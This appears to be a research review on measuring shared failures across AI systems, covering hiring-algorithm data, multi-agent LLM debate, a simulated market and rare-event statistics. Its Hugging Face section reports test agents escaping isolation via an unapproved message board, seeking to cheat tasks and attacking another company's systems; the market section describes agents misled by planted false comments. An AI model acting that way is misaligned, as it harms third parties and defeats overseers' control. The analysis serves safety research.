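The last row fits the records closely without assuming a common vendor. It would take 33 applications to bring the systemic rejection rate below 0.1%, which is not far from the simulation's 25. The two groups of applicants are invented, and the fit doesn't show that real applicants resembled them.

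Bommasani and colleagues answer this kind of objection mainly by comparing the pymetrics records with other hiring data. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and recorded which ones led to contact from the employer. Bommasani and colleagues grouped these applications into "applicants" and found that the results were close to what they would be if employers responded independently. Under independence, 57.7% of applicants with two applications would hear from neither employer, and the actual figure was 58.2%. Across all numbers of applications per applicant, the differences were consistent with chance (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics records may be distinctive of centralised screening.

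This comparison is much weaker than it appears, because the fictitious applicants hardly differed in ways that mattered to employers. Bommasani and colleagues treated two resumes as the same person if they had the same name and matched on characteristics such as race, gender, age group, degree and club membership. Kline and colleagues chose the other details to make all the resumes about equally appealing. According to J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, the degree, clubs and pronouns on a resume did not significantly affect contact rates.

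Kline and colleagues found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, a difference too small to matter here. If half the applicants had a 74.9% chance of hearing nothing from each employer and the other half a 77% chance, then 6.44% would hear nothing from ten employers, compared with 6.39% if everyone had the average chance. A test on a few hundred applicants could not detect that gap. The assumption that employers decide independently would therefore have fitted these data well even if employers strongly agreed about which real applicants were good.

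The design also reduced correlation from another source, the same person handling several of a company's vacancies. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), each of a company's sampled vacancies was in a different US county, partly to make this unlikely. Bommasani and colleagues list further differences between the two datasets, including the types of job and the countries covered. They note that differences in the overall success rate can't explain the result, because the baseline adjusts for them.

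There is still good reason to think the common vendor contributed something. Anyone's performance in a game depends partly on luck and on how they feel that day. If each employer ran its own test, a bad day would affect one application, but pymetrics reuses results for up to 330 days, so one bad day can affect every application the person makes in that time. The size of this effect is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by comparing pairs of applications that used the same game results with pairs where the person played again between applications. If rejections were less correlated in the second group, the difference would roughly measure the harm done by reusing results.

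Sarah Bana, an economist and co-author, says in an interview (Smith 2026, *Q&A*) that the paper contains no causal evidence. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), goes further, describing the tools as increasing racial bias and shutting the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply. The second claim is also too broad because the records include only positions that pymetrics screened. Someone its models always rejected may have found work with an employer that used a different vendor or none. A more complete test would put the same real applicants through several unrelated vendors' systems.

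The results may not carry over to today's screening tools, some of which use language models to read resumes. Such tools from different vendors may share a language model rather than a set of game results. The simulated labour markets described earlier are more relevant to that kind of sharing, although they lack real applicants and decisions.

### Why such records are scarce

Counting systemic failures requires data that link outcomes across organisations, which a single employer doesn't have. A researcher who sends out fictitious applications sees many employers' decisions but not the algorithms behind them, and an auditor who tests an algorithm doesn't see what happened to the people it screened. pymetrics could link outcomes only because it screened for many employers and gave each applicant a single identifier.

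None of the records discussed here has everything that a full measurement would need.

| Record | Real people seeking a service or job | Outcomes linked across systems | Right answer known |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPI audit | No, research datasets | Yes, three services | Yes, from labels |
| Skin lesions | No, a research test set | Yes, two models and two doctors | Yes, from biopsies |
| pymetrics | Yes | Yes, but only within one vendor | No |
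| Fictitious applications | No | Partly, by grouping similar resumes | No |

Access is another obstacle. Anyone can pay to send test inputs to a public service, as the HAPI researchers did, but outsiders usually can't test a hiring system without buying it. On their project's website, Bommasani and colleagues say they are the only group to have independently studied deployed hiring algorithms at scale.

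The researchers could do this because pymetrics volunteered its data. The agreement let the company review a paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not block publication. It also barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it when their access ended, which was scheduled for December 2025. Other researchers therefore can't check the results against the same records unless the company agrees to share them again.

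Other vendors now have little reason to share data. The vendor pymetrics had published an analysis finding no racial disparities large enough to attract legal scrutiny, but the data it shared led to headlines about bias. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their work may discourage companies from sharing data in future. If only vendors that expect good results cooperate, the published evidence will be unrepresentative.

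### Proposals for access and monitoring

For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access. The proposal is based on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which places a similar requirement on online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Of their proposals, this one seems the most likely to improve measurements of shared failure, particularly if researchers could send the same applicants' data to several vendors' systems.

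The researchers also want regulators and auditors to examine each position separately. Under US guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate is possible evidence of discrimination if the difference is statistically significant. When the researchers pooled all positions, no racial group fell below that threshold. When they analyzed positions separately, Black applicants fell below it in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but in its official guidance it appears to tell auditors to merge data from different positions and employers.

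A separate recommendation is for agencies to monitor how many employers depend on the same vendor. HireVue supplied more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies in 2023. An outage or flaw at such a vendor could affect all its clients at once. But Bommasani and colleagues warn that market concentration is not an accurate measure of systemic rejection.

Agencies would therefore need to measure shared outcomes directly, and none of the existing US measures that Bommasani and colleagues discuss does this. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, collects workforce statistics from larger employers. These are anonymous totals, so they cannot be used to track an applicant across employers. The commission's powers also concern characteristics such as race, sex and age, whereas an algorithm might repeatedly reject people who share none of these.

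The researchers suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' databases. Where privacy rules prevent this, they suggest looking for signs of exclusion in surveys of unemployment and job search length. The surveys would be a poor substitute, because many things other than screening affect how long people look for work. A vendor's database is far more informative, but finding out whether two vendors are rejecting the same people requires matching applicants between them.

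Even a perfectly linked database would record rejections without showing which were mistakes. To find that out, employers could let a random sample of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores and then see how they do, as Bana advises in her interview with Smith. If several of a vendor's clients did this and shared the results, the vendor could estimate how often its models wrongly reject the same people. The sample would have to be large, since few applicants apply to several of a vendor's clients and fewer still would be let through by more than one.

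## Studies of agents that influence one another

Most of the measurements so far come from systems that worked separately. Agents that read one another's output can also copy mistakes they would not have made alone, and testing agents separately can't show how often this happens.

Suppose ten agents handle refund requests, each with an error rate of 10%, and they fail independently when tested separately. All ten would then fail on one request in ten billion. In use, however, one agent decides first, and each of the others copies its decision half the time and otherwise decides for itself. Every agent still has an error rate of 10%, but when the first agent fails, each of the others fails with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. All ten therefore fail on 0.1 × 0.55⁹ = 0.046% of requests, or about one in 2,200. Influence could also reduce S if agents tended to copy right answers and ignore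 wrong ones.

Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. In a market, one agent's purchase raises the price that the others see, so the agents in one row of the failure matrix no longer have the same input. The correlation between their failures may also change as the agents keep interacting, in which case a matrix recorded after the first exchange won't describe the tenth.

### Thirty copies of one model

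*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studies teams of up to 30 agents. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann's 1913 study of rope-pulling, in which output per person fell as teams grew. Each agent first answers a question alone. In two further rounds, it sees the other agents' answers and may change its own. The team's final answer is the most common one.

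They compared this discussion with two control conditions. In self-correction, an agent sees its own previous answer, presented as if it came from a teammate. In the noise condition, it sees answers to unrelated questions. Most of the results come from copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answering three sets of questions: 724 multiple-choice questions from difficult MMLU subjects (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 arithmetic word problems without answer options (GSM-Hard), and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They repeated parts of the study with several other models, including a larger Qwen model and a Gemini model from Google.

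They estimate the correlation in a team of N agents from how often the agents agree after the last round:

ρ = (N × A − 1) / (N − 1)

A is the probability that two random draws from the team give the same answer, where both draws may pick the same agent. The formula removes the cases where they do, so ρ is the share of pairs of different agents that agree. If four of five agents answer 42 and the fifth answers 40, six of the ten pairs agree and ρ is 0.6.

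The fitted law assumes that ρ changes with team size as c × N^(−β) and puts this into Kish's formula:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × c × N^(−β))

If β is 0, the effective size can never exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing as agents are added, but more slowly than the team. The published values of c and β come from a related measure of diversity, 2 to the power of the entropy of the team's answers. This measure equals 2 when a team splits evenly between two answers. On GSM-Hard, c was 0.57 and β was about 0.01 after discussion, so 30 agents had an effective size of 1.8. After self-correction, c was 0.34 and β was 0.25, so 30 agents had an effective size of about six.

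A law fitted to teams of two, three and five agents predicted the results for larger teams of the main model with an average error of 5.5%. It was less accurate for teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. On MMLU-Hard, the fitted values imply an effective size of 1.8 for a mixed team of 30 agents, but the measured size was 1.3, compared with 1.1 for copies of one model.

### Agreement and shared error

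This effective size counts agreement on right answers, as does the earlier estimate from votes on cryptography software, so it is not the n_eff of errors. If ten agents are each right 90% of the time, fail independently and never give the same wrong answer, their effective size is 1.2 but the n_eff of their errors is 10.

The measure can also exaggerate diversity, since thirty agents with thirty different wrong answers look very diverse. Bertalanič and Fortuna report the correlation between right and wrong answers (φ) in an appendix, so n_eff can be calculated for errors as well. The next table covers teams of 30 copies of the main model.

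| Questions | Condition | Effective size from answers | φ | n_eff of errors | All 30 gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | Discussion | 1.1 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 30% |
| MMLU-Hard | Self-correction | 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.1 | 24% |
| GSM-Hard | Discussion | 1.8 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 26% |
| GSM-Hard | Self-correction | 6.1 | 0.69 | 1.4 | 3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Discussion | 1.2 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 48% |
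| GPQA-Diamond | Self-correction | 1.3 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 35% |

On GSM-Hard, discussion seems to reduce the team from six effective agents to two, but the effective number measured by errors falls only from 1.4 to 1.1. The agents failed on many of the same problems even before discussion. Discussion mostly made them give the same wrong answer instead of different ones.

For this reason, the last column gives only a minimum for S. It leaves out questions that all 30 agents get wrong but on which they don't all give the same wrong answer, and these are systemic failures too. On GSM-Hard, S was at least 26% after discussion and at least 3% after self-correction, but the two values could be much closer together than 26% and 3%.

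Identical wrong answers still matter to anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability. On GSM-Hard, teams were unanimous on 12% of problems after self-correction, and a quarter of those unanimous answers were wrong. After discussion they were unanimous on 47%, and more than half of those answers were wrong.

Most of the correlation on the multiple-choice questions existed before the agents communicated. On MMLU-Hard, φ was 0.96 when the agents first answered alone. It fell to 0.92 after discussion, and to 0.87 when the agents instead corrected their own answers without discussion. Seeing one another's answers therefore kept the correlation higher than it would otherwise have been, although comparing only the first and last rounds would suggest that discussion reduced it.

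Bertalanič and Fortuna's own figure of 0.96 contradicts their claim that independent sampling has zero correlation by construction. Their follow-up, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), gives a better account, attributing the correlation between separate copies of a model to differences in question difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

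Discussion did not improve accuracy more than self-correction did. On GSM-Hard, the team's accuracy rose from 10% to 26% with discussion and to 28% with self-correction, a difference within the margin of error. In the follow-up, which tested 13 open models, revising answers on school mathematics raised accuracy by 26.5 percentage points with one teammate and by 26.6 with 29. Fortuna and Bertalanič suspect that much of this gain arose because their instructions asked for the answer before the reasoning, so revision gave agents a chance to think first. If so, agents that reason before answering would gain less. This explanation wasn't tested directly, because the follow-up had no condition in which agents revised alone.

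### How agreement builds up over time

Bertalanič and Fortuna also model how agreement grows. The model describes teams that mostly agree already, and the derivation has three steps.

1. An agent with a minority answer sees k teammates. For each one who holds the most common answer, it switches to that answer with probability α. If nearly all of them hold it, the agent keeps its own answer with probability (1 − α)ᵏ.
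2. After τ rounds, the probability that it still has its own answer is (1 − α)ᵏᵗ, where the exponent is k times the number of rounds.
3. Disagreement shrinks by the same factor, so if ρ₀ is the agreement at the start, agreement after τ rounds is about 1 − (1 − ρ₀) × (1 − α)ᵏᵗ.

Suppose agreement starts at 0.8, α is 5% and each agent sees four teammates. Agreement reaches 0.87 after two rounds and 0.94 after six. The model assumes that agents never abandon the most common answer and that this answer doesn't change, so if that answer is wrong, the team still settles on it.

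The model predicts that agreement depends on the number of teammates each agent sees multiplied by the number of rounds (k × τ). This was roughly true on GSM-Hard. In teams of ten, agreement was between 0.48 and 0.54 when the product was 2, and between 0.66 and 0.69 when it was 12. On MMLU-Hard, agreement was already about 0.9 and didn't rise. Where agreement does rise, a published correlation for communicating agents means little unless the number of rounds and teammates is also reported.

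### A simulated market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports experiments in which agents interact and others in which they don't, and its correlation between models comes from the second kind. Seven models each responded separately to 64 trading scenarios that varied the asset's price relative to its true value, its recent trend, its volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, the researchers fitted a line predicting its order from the gap between value and price, then subtracted the prediction from the actual order. They correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Averaging any number of models would remove at most about half of this remaining variation, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

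The leftover behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake. If every model bought less when volatility was high, their leftover behaviour would be correlated even if that caution was sensible, so this correlation is not φ either.

Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, in line with the finding that accurate models share more errors. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. The paper suggests that capable models may notice the same features of a situation, or that training on human preferences may push them towards similar responses, but it tests neither idea. The result for providers is also weak. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven models came from this list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, so even a fairly large effect could have gone undetected.

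The market experiments run for 100 rounds and have a single asset, whose true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the rounds, and falls to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders are language-model agents, and the rest are noise traders, who place random orders. In each round, the price moves in proportion to the average order, and all traders see the new price. The tracking error is the average distance between the price and the true value.

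With ordinary or neutral news, replacing noise traders with agents reduced the tracking error, because the agents bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high. In the adversarial condition, every agent received eight comments in every round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower value. The tracking error in this condition rose with the share of agents. The factor of five to seven mentioned earlier applies to markets with no noise traders left.

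### What the market result depends on

The large error depends on all the agents receiving the same false claim. If each had received a different false claim, some too high and some too low, many of the errors would have cancelled out. The experiment didn't include that condition, so it can't separate the effect of similar models from the effect of identical false claims.

Each simulated market also contained only one model, so the claim that more providers wouldn't solve the problem rests on the separate scenarios, not on a market with mixed models. If the same false comments misled models from every provider, mixing models wouldn't help, but the simulation doesn't show whether this would happen.

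The error also does not depend on having many agents, because the price responds to the average order. A hundred agents that each sell ten shares move the price exactly as far as one agent that sells ten. The paper acknowledges that the effect of population size still needs testing.

The factor of five to seven is also puzzling. Noise traders don't react to the true value, so if the price started at 100, their tracking error would average at least 10, and five to seven times that is 50 to 70. But traders who fully believed the comments would have valued the asset at most 36 below its true value. If the factor is right, the agents must have pushed the price much lower than the comments justified, perhaps by continuing to sell as it fell. Each condition also had only three runs.

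Real markets have traders who would profit from buying an asset priced far below its value, and their buying would limit the error. The simulation had no such traders apart from the agents. The direction of the result seems believable, since agents that trust a false report will trade on it, but the size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to a real market.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face without authorisation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives these counts:

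- OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation.
- About 1,200 of them used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.
- They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.
- About 700 took part in the attack.

The agents that took part were 58% of those on the board but less than 4% of all those launched. Neither figure is the probability that an agent would join by itself, because the agents on the board were those that had found it, and many had been looking for a way to cheat on their task.

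Some of the evidence suggests a shared disposition. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and many had the same kind of faulty task that could not be solved as intended. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier, so the idea of communicating arose at least twice.

Other evidence suggests that the agents influenced one another. After one agent reported progress, participation rose rapidly from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90%. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Hundreds of agents probably could not have changed what they were doing so quickly without the messages. But this doesn't show that agents built on other models would have responded to them in the same way.

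Even a perfect record of the event wouldn't be enough to determine how much each cause contributed. Suppose each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 58% chance of joining. If the event were repeated, between 650 and 750 agents would nearly always join. Now suppose hardly any agent would act alone, but most would follow once others had begun. Some repeats would have almost no participants and others nearly 1,200. A single event with 700 participants is compatible with both scenarios. The incident is only one row in a failure matrix, and calculating φ requires many rows.

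METR couldn't run the main model again to find out, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

### Running the same agents with and without communication

An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same agents the same tasks under several conditions.

| Condition | What each agent sees | What it adds to the condition above |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Only the task | – |
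| Revision alone | Its own earlier work | A second attempt |
| Recorded messages | Messages from an earlier team | Information from other agents |
| Live communication | Messages from its current teammates | Agents responding to one another |

Researchers would calculate φ and S from right and wrong answers in each condition. Agents in the first condition have no contact, so the correlation there comes from shared models, shared information and differences in difficulty. Any increase from the second condition to the fourth comes from communication. Bertalanič and Fortuna's study includes the second and fourth conditions, and φ increased by 0.22 between them on GSM-Hard.

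Each condition needs many separate teams, because 30 agents that have talked to one another are closer to one observation than to 30. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with teams that mix models. Copies of one model may be especially likely to follow one another. If so, their shared disposition would strengthen influence, and communication would raise φ more in teams of copies than in mixed teams.

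The same design would work for studying the behaviour in the July incident, as long as the agents had no access to real systems. Researchers could give copies of a model the same impossible tasks, with a message board in half of the runs, and count how many copies break the rules. If about as many break them without the board, the model and the tasks are the main cause. If rule-breaking is rare without the board and common with it, testing agents separately would have missed most of the risk.

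## Estimating shared failure when failures are rare and costly

Counting shared failures works only if agents fail often enough in a test. Suppose a company uses agent A, with agent B as a backup, and each wrongly deletes a customer's records on one task in 10,000. The company wants to know how often both would do so on the same task. If they fail independently, the answer is one task in 100 million.

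When agents A and B have the same small error rate p, the error correlation φ is almost equal to c, the share of A's failures on which B also fails. The exact relationship is φ = (c − p) / (1 − p). Neither agent fails on most of the test tasks, and those tasks provide almost no information about c.

A test of 200,000 tasks would produce about 20 failures by A. Suppose B handles all 20 correctly. The measured φ is then −0.0001, which looks like independence. But even if B failed on 14% of the tasks that A fails, there would be a 5% chance of no overlap in 20 failures (0.86²⁰). The company can be 95% confident only that c is below about 14%. The joint failure rate could therefore be as high as 1.4 in 100,000, about 1,400 times the independent rate.

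B's failures don't help estimate shared failure. B will also fail on about 20 of the 200,000 tasks, but knowing that A got those right is the same as knowing that the two agents never failed on the same task.

### Confidence limits without a joint failure

The 14% limit is a Clopper-Pearson limit, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. For K failures in n trials, the upper end of a 95% interval is the failure rate at which K or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which K or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If only the upper limit matters, one can put the whole 5% on that side, as in the 14% example.

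With no failures in n trials, the one-sided limit is the rate r that solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 200,000 tasks without a joint failure, it gives a limit of 1.5 in 100,000, nearly the same as the limit calculated from A's 20 failures.

| Joint failure rate to rule out | Multiple of the independent rate | Tasks needed, with no joint failure |
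|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 300 million |

In the last row, even independent agents would produce about three joint failures, so the company would need an even larger test. These figures assume that the tasks are drawn independently from the agents' real work, so ten slightly reworded versions of one request count as closer to one task than to ten.

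Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate an interval, fails when the data contain few or no joint failures. It draws rows from the failure matrix at random, with replacement, recalculates the statistic and repeats this many times. If no row contains a joint failure, no resample can contain one, so the interval for the joint failure rate runs from zero to zero. With one joint failure, the interval is still too narrow, because most resamples contain between zero and three joint failures, whereas the Clopper-Pearson interval extends to 5.6.

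The lower limit is also uninformative when no shared failures are observed. Chen uses it to cap the accuracy of any method that picks one of several models' answers. For mathematics, the lower limit is 3.0%, so no such method is likely to exceed 97% accuracy. For multiple-choice science, the models never all failed the same question, so the lower limit is zero and the cap is 100%.

### Limits on proving reliability by testing

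Engineers of flight-control software met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it fails would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

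Redundancy seems to avoid this, because three moderately reliable programs with a majority vote could form a very reliable system. If each program fails once in a million executions and runs once a second, independent failures would defeat the vote in any given hour with a probability of about one in 100 million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the probability anywhere from zero to about 1%. (The true maximum is about half that, since at least two programs must fail to defeat the vote.)

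They also show how a long test can miss shared failures. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. In 100 years of testing, each program would fail about nine times, but there is a 92% chance that no two would fail together. An engineer who then assumed the failures were independent would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

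Butler and Finelli argue that a mathematical model of joint failure can't remove the difficulty either. The system's failure rate depends directly on how often two programs fail together, so an error in the joint rate carries over to the system's rate. A model could predict the joint rate from quantities that are easier to measure, but checking the prediction for very reliable programs would require the same impossible test.

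Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with data. For someone with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 1,000 is only 50%.

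AI agents are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because many copies can work in parallel. If a task takes a minute, 1,000 copies can finish 30 million tasks in three weeks. Butler and Finelli accept that testing becomes feasible for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. A company that could afford the computing could therefore rule out joint failure rates down to a fairly low level.

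Testers also need to trust their grading. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap simulation has made much longer tests possible. As a result, doubts about the test equipment, and about the procedure that decides whether an output is right, matter more. Suppose each agent fails on at most one task in 10,000. If a grader wrongly marks both agents as failing on one task in a million, the measured joint failure rate will be at least 100 times the rate expected if failures were independent, even if the agents never fail together. A grader that shares a blind spot with both agents would cause the opposite error by passing the joint failures the test was meant to find.

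Costly failures are also hard to measure because testers can't let an agent delete real records 20 times to see whether a second agent would do the same. They have to use a copy of the company's systems, which may lack whatever causes the failure in practice.

### Whether common errors predict rare ones

Common errors provide more data for measuring correlation than rare failures do, but the results may not carry over to rare failures. The "tail" that Chen measured consists of a few per cent of ordinary benchmark questions, so it is hundreds of times as common as the deletions in the example. The causes may also differ. A competition problem that every model gets wrong is probably just hard, whereas an agent might delete the wrong records because of a misleading file name or a broken tool.

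Even with the same underlying link between agents, the estimate of shared failure depends on what one assumes stays constant. Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of benchmark tasks with a φ of 0.25, which corresponds to a tetrachoric correlation of 0.5. The next table applies four assumptions to deletions, which each agent makes once in 10,000 tasks.

| Assumption about the rare failures | Joint failures per 100 million tasks | Chance that none of 20 failures is shared |
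|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 1 | 99.8% |
| The tetrachoric correlation is still 0.5 | 230 | 62% |
| φ is still 0.25 | 2,500 | 0.3% |
| Every failure is shared | 10,000 | 0% |

Finding no overlap in 20 failures would be good evidence against the last two assumptions, but would hardly help in choosing between the first two, which differ by a factor of 230.

There are several reasons to expect more overlap among rare failures than among common ones. Developers can fix the mistakes their tests reveal, so if they use similar tests, the remaining mistakes will be ones that all those tests miss. Unusual situations are also likely to be scarce in everyone's training data. Some rare failures come from outside the model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give as examples a bad update and a compromised software component, either of which could affect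 a whole fleet of agents at once. They add that a population built on one model may attract attackers, because the reward for a successful attack can grow with the number of agents while the cost stays the same.

Other reasons suggest less overlap. Some rare failures come only from the randomness in a language model's output. If every task carried the same one-in-10,000 risk from this source, two separate agents would fail independently. Rare failures may also come from many small faults that differ from system to system. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. Finally, tempting wrong options and mistakes in answer keys make benchmark errors look alike, but they have no obvious counterpart when an agent deletes a file.

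As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the share of failures that agents have in common depends on whether the risk is spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in a few. If one task in 5,000 makes each agent fail half the time and all other tasks are safe, the error rate is still one in 10,000, but half of A's failures are shared. If all tasks are equally risky, only 0.01% of A's failures are shared. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but running the same tasks many times can distinguish them.

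### Testing more of the hard cases

A company can use importance sampling to make failures less rare in its tests. It includes more of the tasks on which it expects failures, then weights the results to reflect how common those tasks are in practice.

Suppose 2% of tasks involve customers with duplicate accounts, and both agents fail on one in 1,000 of these. That is two joint failures per 100,000 tasks overall. If the company tests 50,000 random tasks, it should find about one joint failure. If it instead tests 40,000 tasks with duplicate accounts, it should find about 40. Multiplying the rate of 40 in 40,000 by 2% gives the overall rate of two per 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.7 per 100,000.

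The method is weaker for the other 98% of tasks. If the company runs its remaining 10,000 tests on those and finds no joint failures, their joint failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three. That could add 29 joint failures per 100,000 tasks overall, almost 15 times the number from duplicate accounts. The method gives a precise answer only if the company already knows that joint failures are very unlikely in those other tasks.

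Because c depends only on tasks that A fails, the company can estimate it by collecting A's failures from its records and running B on just those tasks. With 20 incidents, this takes 20 runs of B instead of 200,000. Showing with 95% confidence that B shares fewer than 1% of A's failures would take about 300 incidents, with B failing none of those tasks. The incidents must be typical of A's failures. People notice some failures more easily than others, and if B tends to share the ones that nobody noticed, the estimate will be too low.

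### Making rare outputs more likely

Failures can also come from randomness in a model's output. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) holds the input fixed and estimates how often a model would produce a specified kind of output.

1. They train a modified copy of the model to produce the rare output more often, while limiting how far the copy departs from the original.
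2. They draw outputs from the copy and check which ones contain the rare event.
3. They weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. An output that the copy makes 1,000 times as likely therefore counts for a thousandth.

The tests covered more than 300 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Some events had probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the compute used to train the copy. Individual estimates could still be poor. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate for such events, the average 95th-percentile error was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

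The main danger is what Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. Suppose a model could delete records through a command or a settings page, but the modified copy learns only the command. Most samples will contain no deletions through the settings page, so the estimate will usually be too low. In the few samples that do contain one, its weight will be huge and the estimate may be far too high.

Other methods avoid training a modified copy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but regularly shifts effort towards partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides the path to the event into stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each one. Four stages with a 10% chance each would give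 a probability of one in 10,000. The same paper reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest events, and so estimates their probability as zero.

All three papers estimate failures for one model at a time, but their results could be combined. If A fails on a task with probability a and B with probability b, and their runs are independent, both fail with probability a × b. Averaging this product over tasks gives the joint failure rate, as in Littlewood and Miller's model, without anyone having to observe a joint failure. For example, if A fails 1% of its runs on a task and B fails 2%, both fail in about one of every 5,000 paired runs. Observing 20 joint failures would take about 100,000 pairs, but 2,000 separate runs of each agent would give reasonable estimates of a and b.

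This seems the most promising way to apply these methods to several agents, but it has two weaknesses. Errors in a and b multiply, so if both estimates are 16 times too low, the joint estimate is about 250 times too low. The method also requires the runs to be independent once the task is fixed, and they won't be if the agents exchange messages or rely on a search tool that sometimes returns bad results to both.

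### Stress tests

In a stress test, researchers make conditions harsher until failures become common enough to count. They might give agents very long documents, conflicting instructions or faulty tools. To estimate failures under normal conditions from the results, they must assume that failures have the same causes in both conditions.

This is reasonable for a bridge, where a heavier load has a predictable effect, but much less so for software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures tend to come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of an identifiable stress. They consider stress testing useful for finding faults but not for measuring reliability. A stress test can also create the correlation it measures. If a researcher switches off a tool that two agents share, both will fail, even if the tool almost never stops working in practice.

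Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that cause failures, has similar limits. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that it may find failures too rare ever to occur in use. It may also miss important failures by searching in the wrong place.

A stress test is more useful when other data show how often the stress occurs. Suppose both agents delete the wrong records whenever a shared database returns outdated account numbers, and the database's logs record this happening in one task in 50,000. The joint failure rate is then at least 1 in 50,000, even though the company has never seen both agents fail in normal use. The true rate could be higher, because conditions that nobody thought to test may also make both agents fail.

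### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to a failure but didn't, such as when a confirmation screen stops an agent from deleting the wrong records. Near misses are more common than failures, so a company can measure how often two agents have them on the same tasks. To estimate shared failure, it then multiplies that rate by the chance that a near miss becomes a failure.

Suppose agents A and B each have a near miss on 1% of tasks, and 1% of near misses get past the safeguards. Each agent then fails once in 10,000 tasks. If half of A's near misses occur on tasks where B has one too, both have a near miss on 0.5% of tasks. If the safeguards work independently for the two agents, they fail together on 0.5% × 1% × 1% of tasks, or 1 in 2 million. If both agents instead rely on the same confirmation screen, and its faults let both near misses through or neither, they fail together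 on 0.5% × 1% of tasks, or 1 in 20,000.

The two results differ by a factor of 100, although they use the same near-miss data. The estimate depends on whether the final safeguard fails for both agents at once, which is itself a rare joint failure. Near misses can also be misleading if the worst failures have no warning stage. For example, an agent that selects the wrong customer with high confidence may never trigger the confirmation screen.

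### Pooled common-cause data

Nuclear safety analysts have dealt with a similar lack of data by pooling records from many plants. Two emergency pumps may never fail together at a given plant, but the records of hundreds of plants may contain several such events. The analysts use these records to estimate the beta factor (the share of a component's failures that have a common cause) and multiply it by the component's failure rate to find how often the whole group fails together.

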